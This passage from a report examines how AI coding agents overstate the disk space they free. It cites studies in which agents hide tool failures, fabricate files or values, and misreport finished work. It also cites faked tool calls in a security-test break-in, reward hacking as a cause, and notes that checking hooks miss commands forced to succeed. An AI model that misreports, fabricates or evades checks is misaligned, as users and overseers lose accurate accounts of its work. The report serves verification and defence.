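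A simple program that counted words and pairs of words did better, scoring about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of conversations, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. But half of the flagged conversations were false alarms, and the program's accuracy fell when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

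All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. OverclaimBench also used a model as a judge, but gave it a list of the files the agent had left untouched, so the judge didn't have to infer what had happened from the agent's message. A judge of a cleanup would similarly need the df readings as well as the final message.

### Failed tools

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report when they can't do what the user asked. They gave 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file. The models often hid the problem:

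| Obstacle | Average share of tasks with no report of the problem | Range between models |
|---|---:|---:|
| The tool for reading a file is broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| There is no tool for downloading a file | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one the user had asked for. This happened in 45 per cent of the tasks where the requested file didn't exist.

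Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed that demand, the share of hidden failures fell in all three models they retested, for example from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent for GLM-4.5. A user who asks an agent to reply only with the number of gigabytes freed also leaves it little room to explain a problem. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual helped too, but the same three models still hid the problem in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

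Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that a clear error message could make a large difference to how often agents responded dishonestly. The agents had to look up an exact value, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable answer. With a prompt like those used in real products, 14.1 per cent of responses were dishonest. The model either gave a value that the tool's output didn't support or invented a reason for withholding one.

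None of the responses was dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3 per cent were when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out. Most of the results come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although in tests on three others the prompt also affected how often models made up values.

The two studies seem to disagree, because the broken tools in Guo and colleagues' tasks also returned error messages, and most models still hid the failure. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. An agent can't easily work around a missing account balance, but it can guess an answer from a list or carry on with the next step. A cleanup is closer to the tasks where the agent can continue, since it can still finish and report a total after one of thirty deletions fails.

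Many cleanup problems produce no error, as when a snapshot still holds the deleted blocks. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, the agent could see that a value was missing or damaged, but a du total looks valid. This makes an honest mistake even easier.

### Real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. They found 16,118 episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A model did most of the sorting, and two experts who checked 200 of the episodes judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

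In 22.58 per cent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. For example, it might say that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not. There were about 3,640 such episodes, so at most 18 per cent of sessions contained one. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers could count a false report only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation. A user who never runs df has no reason to object to a false claim of "freed 40 GB", so that claim would not be counted.

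Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66 per cent) than in code editors (20.36 per cent). Its share also grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall number of problems per user message fell. The growth doesn't show that agents became less honest, because a category's share can grow when other problems become rarer, and command-line sessions were more common in the later months. When the researchers analysed the two kinds of session separately, the increase was too small to rule out chance in either.

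### What developers report about their own models

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours it found in its models' coding work. Smyth and colleagues don't quote any rates from these cards, and companies can define and test such behaviour differently, so the cards are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

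OverclaimBench didn't include three newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so its results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 may not apply to their successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 5, with gains in coding and work as an agent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that testers found those two models communicated more clearly than earlier versions, though a clear message can still contain a wrong figure.

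### Possible causes

The leading explanation for overstatement is that the way companies train agents can reward it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sees only the final message, "freed 40 GB" may score better than "deleted 40 GB, but available space hasn't changed", even when only the second is true. A model can then learn to write reports that look successful.

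Smyth and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has described agents as pursuing "apparent success" in this way, and that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

Another explanation, goal misgeneralisation, doesn't require the grader to make mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough, an agent that reports finishing a task has nearly always finished it. Training then rewards a model that has learned to finish the work and one that has learned to say it has about equally. The two models behave differently only when a task is so long or difficult that the agent doesn't finish it.

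Guo and colleagues suggest a further cause. When a tool fails, the agent often gets only a short message in the middle of a long task, with no instructions about what to do next, so it may treat the failure as minor and carry on.

After o3, OpenAI tried to stop its models from overstating their work by training them on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never hid the problem when the file to download didn't exist. But it hid the problem in 72.5 per cent of tasks when it had no download tool, and in 62.5 per cent when the file-reading tool was broken. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The training may have taught the models to admit some kinds of failure and not others, but these tests weren't designed to measure its effect.

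Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether rewarding apparent success causes overclaiming. Testing this directly would mean training otherwise identical models with different graders, one that sees only the final message and one that also checks it against the record. Testing for goal misgeneralisation would mean comparing models trained only on tasks they can easily finish with models that also practise on tasks they often leave incomplete.

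Checking an agent's record works only if the record is genuine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 records from the incident, according to Smyth and colleagues. That was an extreme case, but it gives users a reason to run df themselves when the result matters.

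If apparent success is the main cause, agents should overstate more often when asked for a specific amount of space than when the request is open-ended. An agent that has freed 18 GB can report that figure as a success if the user asked for "some space", but not if the user asked for 40 GB. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same files and changing only the request, on a disk where a snapshot holds a known part of the deleted data. An agent that reported 40 GB after df showed only 18 GB more free space would be overclaiming, while one that relied on du and never ran df would be making an honest error.

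## How to word the report

An agent can take careful readings and still leave the user unsure what happened. In January 2026, the owner of a MacBook Pro with a 494 GB disk published an account of a cleanup with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude surveyed the disk and proposed a plan. After the owner approved it, Claude deleted Docker data, Python environments, caches and leftovers from unused apps. The account contains four different totals:

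| Figure | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Headline | 200 GB |
| Rise in available space, from 7 to 220 GB | 213 GB |
| Sum of the itemised list | 163.6 GB |
| Sum of the two phases, "about 150" and "another 75" | 225 GB |

Used space fell from 487 to 274 GB, which also gives a measured gain of 213 GB. That is 13 GB more than the headline figure. The owner, not Claude, wrote this account, so it isn't evidence of how accurately Claude reports its work. But an agent writing a report has the same kinds of figures to choose from.

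Most of the gap between the listed total and the space gained comes from the second phase. The headings for the first phase add up to about 146 GB, close to the owner's figure of 150 GB. Those for the second phase add up to only about 17 GB, compared with the owner's 75 GB. Docker's disk file may have shrunk late, or old snapshots may have expired. A timestamped reading of free space between the phases would have helped show when the extra space came back.

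The owner listed two caches as cleared, one of 3.8 GB and one of 2.5 GB, then found both still there and cleared them again. An agent that counted the commands it ran, without checking the folders afterwards, would have overstated the space freed by 6.3 GB at that point and might have counted the same caches twice by the end.

The account also leaves some doubt about the 213 GB. The owner started with df but illustrated the final figure with macOS's storage display, which may include purgeable space. A later sentence puts free space at 202 GB instead of 220. The owner could have removed the doubt by naming the source of each reading.

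### What a sound report contains

The problems in this account, and the causes of missing space in earlier sections, suggest five things to report:

1. The measured gain, with both readings, the disk and the command that produced them.
2. The removed size, labelled as the size of the deleted items.
3. Any space still in use, what holds it, and what would release it.
4. Anything the agent couldn't do or didn't check.
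5. Anything that will grow back.

The January account handles part of the fourth item well by recording that macOS refused to delete 14 GB of old simulator data and three update snapshots. But the agent surveyed the home folder by running `du` on `~/*` and discarding error messages. That pattern skips hidden folders, including the one where 6 GB of Podman data turned up in a later round. An agent that searched this way should report "I didn't search hidden folders or folders I couldn't read" rather than "I searched your home folder".

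The fifth item matters because caches are easy to delete but refill quickly. One of the two stubborn caches, used by the Python installer pip, appears again at 2.5 GB in the owner's list of what was left at the end.

The agent's own program can also fill the disk. Classmethod's *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* describes a Claude Code log folder that grew to 42 GB in a week, and another case where saved file history took up 300 GB. In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes writing a script to clear a log database's temporary file and end the Codex processes that held it open. An agent can't easily end its own processes in the middle of a task, so its report should ask the user to quit and reopen the program.

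A simple cleanup needs a much shorter report. If an agent deletes 12 GB of downloads and available space rises by 12 GB, two sentences are enough.

### Sentences that the evidence allows

When the gain and the removed size differ, the wording should depend on what the agent found:

| Cause of the gap | Evidence | What the agent can write |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, because there was no second reading | A du total | "I deleted 40 GB of files. I haven't measured how much space this freed." |
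| The files are in the Trash | Their new location | "I moved 40 GB to the Trash. This frees no space until you empty it." |
| A program has a deleted file open | A line from lsof | "The web server still has a deleted 5 GB log open." |
| The files have other names | Link counts from before the deletion | "3 GB is still in use because the same files also appear in your backup folder." |
| A snapshot, of unknown size | A snapshot older than the deletion, and an unexplained remainder | "A snapshot from this morning probably holds the other 12 GB." |
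| Purgeable space on a Mac | No change in df, but more "available" in Disk Utility | "macOS counts 40 GB as purgeable, but that space isn't free yet." |
| A virtual disk | A gain in the guest, and no reading on the host | "This freed 30 GB inside the virtual machine. I can't see your Mac's own disk." |
| A reserve | Used space down 6 GB, available space up 2 GB | "The deletion released 6 GB, but 4 GB of that refilled the administrator's reserve." |
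| Other programs writing | The size of their new files | "Your build wrote 2 GB during the cleanup." |
| A gain larger than the removed size | Both figures | "Available space rose by 119 GiB, but I deleted only 13 GiB. I don't know what released the rest." |
| Not found | Checks that found nothing | "Another 10 GB hasn't come back, and I haven't found the cause." |

The word "probably" appears only in the snapshot row because the agent inferred that cause. It saw the open log in lsof, so it can state that as a fact. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends the same distinction. Its sample instruction tells the model to point out whatever it hasn't verified and to state verified work "plainly without hedging".

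Predictions need more care than observations. When Apple's tmutil command makes a local snapshot, it prints a note that such snapshots "may be removed at any time", as The Eclectic Light Company reports. An agent could easily turn this into the prediction "macOS will free the space when you need it", but the August 2026 tests showed that macOS sometimes fails to do so.

### A poor report and a good one

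In the earlier example, an agent deleted 40 GB and available space rose by 18 GB, from 20 to 38 GB. A poor report might read:

> Cleanup complete! I freed up to 40 GB by removing old downloads, build files and logs. Any remaining space will be reclaimed automatically.

The 40 GB is the removed size, and the agent's own df readings show that it isn't the amount of space freed. The last sentence is also wrong, because the files that have other names will stay on the disk.

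A good report gives the same user a figure they can check:

> Available space on /home has risen by 18 GB, from 20 GB before the cleanup to 38 GB now (df at 14:10 and 14:35).
>
> I deleted everything on the list you approved, which took up 40 GB. About 20 GB of that is still in use:
>
> - The web server has a deleted 5 GB log open. Restarting it should free that space but would briefly interrupt the site.
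> - A snapshot from this morning probably holds about 12 GB. I couldn't measure its share.
> - Another 3 GB of files have hard links in your backup folder, so their data is still there.
>
> Your build wrote another 2 GB during the cleanup. The list included a 6 GB package cache, which will grow again as you install packages.
>
> Do you want me to restart the web server?

A user who reads only the first paragraph gets the right figure. Those who read on can check the arithmetic (40 − 20 − 2 = 18). The only decision for the user comes at the end, after the report has explained its downside.

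If the user mentioned a purpose, the report should start with whether there is now enough space for it. Someone who needs 30 GB for a system update mainly wants to know that 38 GB is available, which is enough.

### "Freed", "removed", "reclaimable" and "up to"

"Freed" suggests that the user can now store that much more, so it is the right word for the measured gain. "Available space rose by 18 GB" is safer because it makes no claim about the cause, and it is the better wording when the gain is larger than the size of the removed files or when other programs were active. "Removed" and "deleted" describe what happened to the files, so they are accurate whether or not available space increased.

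"Reclaimable" is a tool's estimate of what a future cleanup could free. In the January cleanup, the owner recorded Docker's estimates first and then the amounts that the prune commands freed:

| | Size | Reclaimable | Freed, as listed after the prune |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images | 87 GB | 46 GB | 8.8 GB |
| Volumes | 47 GB | 47 GB | 47.6 GB |
| Build cache | 51 GB | 21 GB | 51.2 GB |
| Total | 185 GB | 114 GB | 107.6 GB |

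The estimated total was only 6 per cent too high, but that was luck, because two larger errors mostly cancelled out. The estimate was about 37 GB too high for images and about 30 GB too low for the build cache. Images and build cache can share data, which may explain part of both errors. An agent that proposed removing only the images and promised to free 46 GB would have been badly wrong.

"Up to 40 GB" is true of any result from zero to 40, so the user learns very little from it. Before a cleanup, an upper limit can be useful if the agent knows it and also gives a lower limit, as in "between 2 and 10 GB, depending on whether a snapshot also holds these files". After a cleanup, the agent can measure the result, so it has no reason to write "up to".

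### Rounding and tool totals

The readings and the gain should have the same number of decimal places and still agree after rounding. If a rise of 18.2 GB, from 20.4 to 38.6, appears as "18 GB, from 20 to 39", a user who subtracts gets 19.

If other disk activity means the deletions could have freed anywhere from 18.4 to 21.6 GB, "about 20 GB" is a better estimate than "19.97 GB", because the extra decimals don't make the figure more reliable. The df readings can stay exact, since they record what df printed.

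Rounding up is risky when the user needs a specific amount of space. An agent that finds 29.6 GB available shouldn't report "30 GB" to someone whose update needs 30 GB.

A figure that a cleanup command prints needs its source beside it. In *Completely Out of Disk Space*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, someone ran its cleanup command and got the line "Total reclaimed space: 5.436GB". Three decimal places make the figure look like a precise measurement of the disk, which it may not be. An agent could quote it like this:

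> The cleanup command reported 5.436 GB reclaimed. Available space rose by 4.9 GB, from 3.1 to 8.0 GB.

If the agent took no readings, the second sentence should be "I didn't measure the change in available space". The agent should keep the tool's own unit.

### One number, short caveats and a noisy df

Many users want a single number. MacStories' *How I Freed Up 400 GB of Storage on My Mac*, another account of a cleanup with Claude Code, has one in its headline. A report can do the same, as long as the number is the measured gain. The good report above opens with 18 GB and includes other figures for readers who wonder what happened to the rest.

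A more serious objection is that caveats bury the result. A report with eleven warnings may be accurate and still mislead, because the user stops reading before the one that matters. Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 recommends opening with the outcome and dropping "details that don't change what the reader would do next". By that test, the report should mention the open log, because the user can restart the server, but omit a 40 MB difference in filesystem metadata.

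The 3 GB of files with other names fails this test because it calls for no action, but it is still worth one short line in the report. Without it, the figures wouldn't add up, and a user who checked them would have reason to distrust the rest. If there are many small causes, the agent can combine them and keep the details in a log.

Every program on the computer affects df, but this noise is often small compared with the error from reporting the removed size instead. In the 40 GB example, the build changed the df result by 2 GB, while reporting the removed size would have overstated the gain by 22 GB. Even the log folder that grew by 42 GB in a week added only about 0.1 GB in an average half hour.

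Classmethod also cites a report of much faster writing by Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, at 8 to 13 GB in an hour, or roughly 4 to 6 GB during a half-hour cleanup. Much of that may have replaced existing data, so available space could have fallen by far less. When the noise is that large compared with the space freed, the agent should give a range or repeat the reading once the disk is quieter. For a 300 MB cleanup on a busy disk, the agent may do best to report the size of what it removed and add that the change in available space was too small to measure.

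### Instructions that ask for evidence

Users can put these rules in their request. Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 suggests telling the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" before it reports progress. Anthropic, which sells the model, says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its own tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but it gives no figures. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which also covers newer models, advises developers to test any technique measured on one model before relying on it with another.

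This instruction should help with overclaims but may not prevent honest errors, because a du total of 40 GB is also a tool result, and an agent could treat it as evidence for "freed 40 GB". A cleanup needs something more specific:

```
Read available space with df before the first deletion and after the last.
Use "freed" only for the difference between those two readings.
Give the size of the deleted files separately.
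List anything you could not delete or did not check.
```

It is also worth asking for a final summary at all, since Anthropic notes that its latest models may skip one to be efficient.

In its advice on using Claude Code, Anthropic recommends having Claude show evidence, such as the command it ran and its output, instead of asserting success. For a cleanup, that means the lines of df output from before and after. The user can then see if the second reading is missing, a reading came from the wrong disk or the subtraction is wrong. To catch output that the agent made up or copied wrongly, the user has to compare it with the program's record of commands.

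It is easy to forget to type the instructions each time. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every conversation, but Anthropic warns that Claude may ignore rules in it if the file is too long. The instructions are better placed in a skill, a file of instructions that Claude loads only for a certain kind of task. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) shows how to add a check to the end of a skill so that Claude runs it before reporting completion, and recommends trying the skill on a new task to confirm the check runs. A cleanup skill could include both readings. Using a skill makes forgetting less likely, but the model may still fail to follow the instructions.

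### A second model that checks the condition

With Claude Code's /goal command, the user types a condition, and a separate model decides after each turn whether Claude has met it. If not, Claude keeps working. OpenAI offers a similar feature in Codex and tells users to specify what the agent shouldn't change and which commands or files would prove its progress.

According to Anthropic, the evaluator reads the conversation but can't run commands or open files. It can therefore notice that the second df reading is missing, or that Claude reports 40 GB in its final message when the readings differ by 18 GB. It can't discover a snapshot if Claude never listed the snapshots, or that Claude measured a virtual disk when the user was worried about the real one.

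If the condition were "40 GB more available", the evaluator would keep sending Claude back to work after a gain of 18 GB, and the easiest way to continue would be to delete more files. A safer condition sets requirements for the report: "The conversation contains df readings from before and after the approved deletions, and the final message gives the difference. Delete nothing that isn't on the approved list."

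The evaluator is also a language model and can make mistakes. In earlier tests, model judges often accepted a confident closing message. A condition that names specific readings reduces the guesswork.

### Hooks that run a script

A hook is a script that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in a session. Anthropic describes instructions in CLAUDE.md as advisory and hooks as deterministic, since the program runs the script whatever the model decides to do. Two hooks are enough to check a cleanup:

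1. A UserPromptSubmit hook runs when the user sends a message. It adds the time and the available bytes to a log, so the message in which the user approves the list also produces the "before" reading.
2. A Stop hook runs when Claude finishes its answer. It takes another reading and compares the difference with the figure in Claude's final message.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a Stop hook receives the text of Claude's final message and can prevent Claude from stopping. If the message claims 40 GB was freed but available space rose by only 18 GB, the hook's script can give both numbers as the reason for blocking the stop, and Claude has to continue. The comparison is most reliable if the instructions require a fixed line, such as "Available: 20.0 GB before, 38.0 GB after", because a script that searches ordinary prose for numbers could mistake the size of the deleted files for the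 space gained.

Claude Code overrides the Stop hook and ends the turn if the hook has blocked it eight times in a row with no tool call in between. The hook doesn't run if the user interrupts Claude or an API error ends the turn. A hook in the user's personal settings on a laptop also doesn't apply to cloud sessions.

Claude Code can run a hook that takes the first reading immediately before any command that matches a pattern such as `rm *`. That pattern doesn't cover a Docker prune or a Python script that deletes files, so the hook could miss those deletions. Anthropic calls the filter best-effort and recommends the permission system for blocking anything that must never run.

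Another hook runs when a command fails. It could record every `rm` that returned an error, which would reveal when an agent claims to have deleted a folder but 1.5 GB of it is still there. The hook won't run if the agent made the command always return success, for example by ending it with `|| true`.

A matching figure shows only that Claude reported the readings correctly. The hook can't detect whether the deletions caused the gain in free space or whether the agent deleted the right files. If the hook checks the wrong disk, it will approve a wrong report every time.

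### A script the user runs

The most independent check doesn't involve the agent's software at all. This script takes a reading, waits while the agent works in another window, and takes a second one:

```
#!/bin/bash
avail() { df -Pk "$1" | awk 'NR==2 {print $4}'; }
before=$(avail "$1")
read -r -p "Run the cleanup, then press Enter. "
after=$(avail "$1")
awk -v b="$before" -v a="$after" 'BEGIN {
  printf "Available: %.1f GB before, %.1f GB after, change %+.1f GB\n",
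  b*1.024e-6, a*1.024e-6, (a-b)*1.024e-6 }'
```

If the user saves the script as gain.sh, `bash gain.sh /home` measures the disk that holds /home on Linux, and `bash gain.sh /System/Volumes/Data` measures the main disk on a Mac. For the 40 GB example, the script would print "Available: 20.0 GB before, 38.0 GB after, change +18.0 GB". It converts df's 1,024-byte units to GB, the unit the Finder uses.

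Checking an agent this way fits what people already do. Anthropic surveyed 129 participants in its Claude Academy courses and found that they usually checked Claude's work by comparing it with something external, though people who take these courses may check more carefully than most. The biggest barrier was a lack of expertise in the subject. That barrier is low here, because nobody needs to understand inodes to see whether a number rose by 18 or 40.

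The script works with any agent and would reveal that a figure was false even if the agent had invented its df output. In January, it would have shown the owner a change of 213 GB, assuming the published readings were right. But it gives only the total change, and if the user presses Enter too early, it misses space that becomes free later. When its result differs from the agent's, the user should first check that both measured the same disk over the same period.
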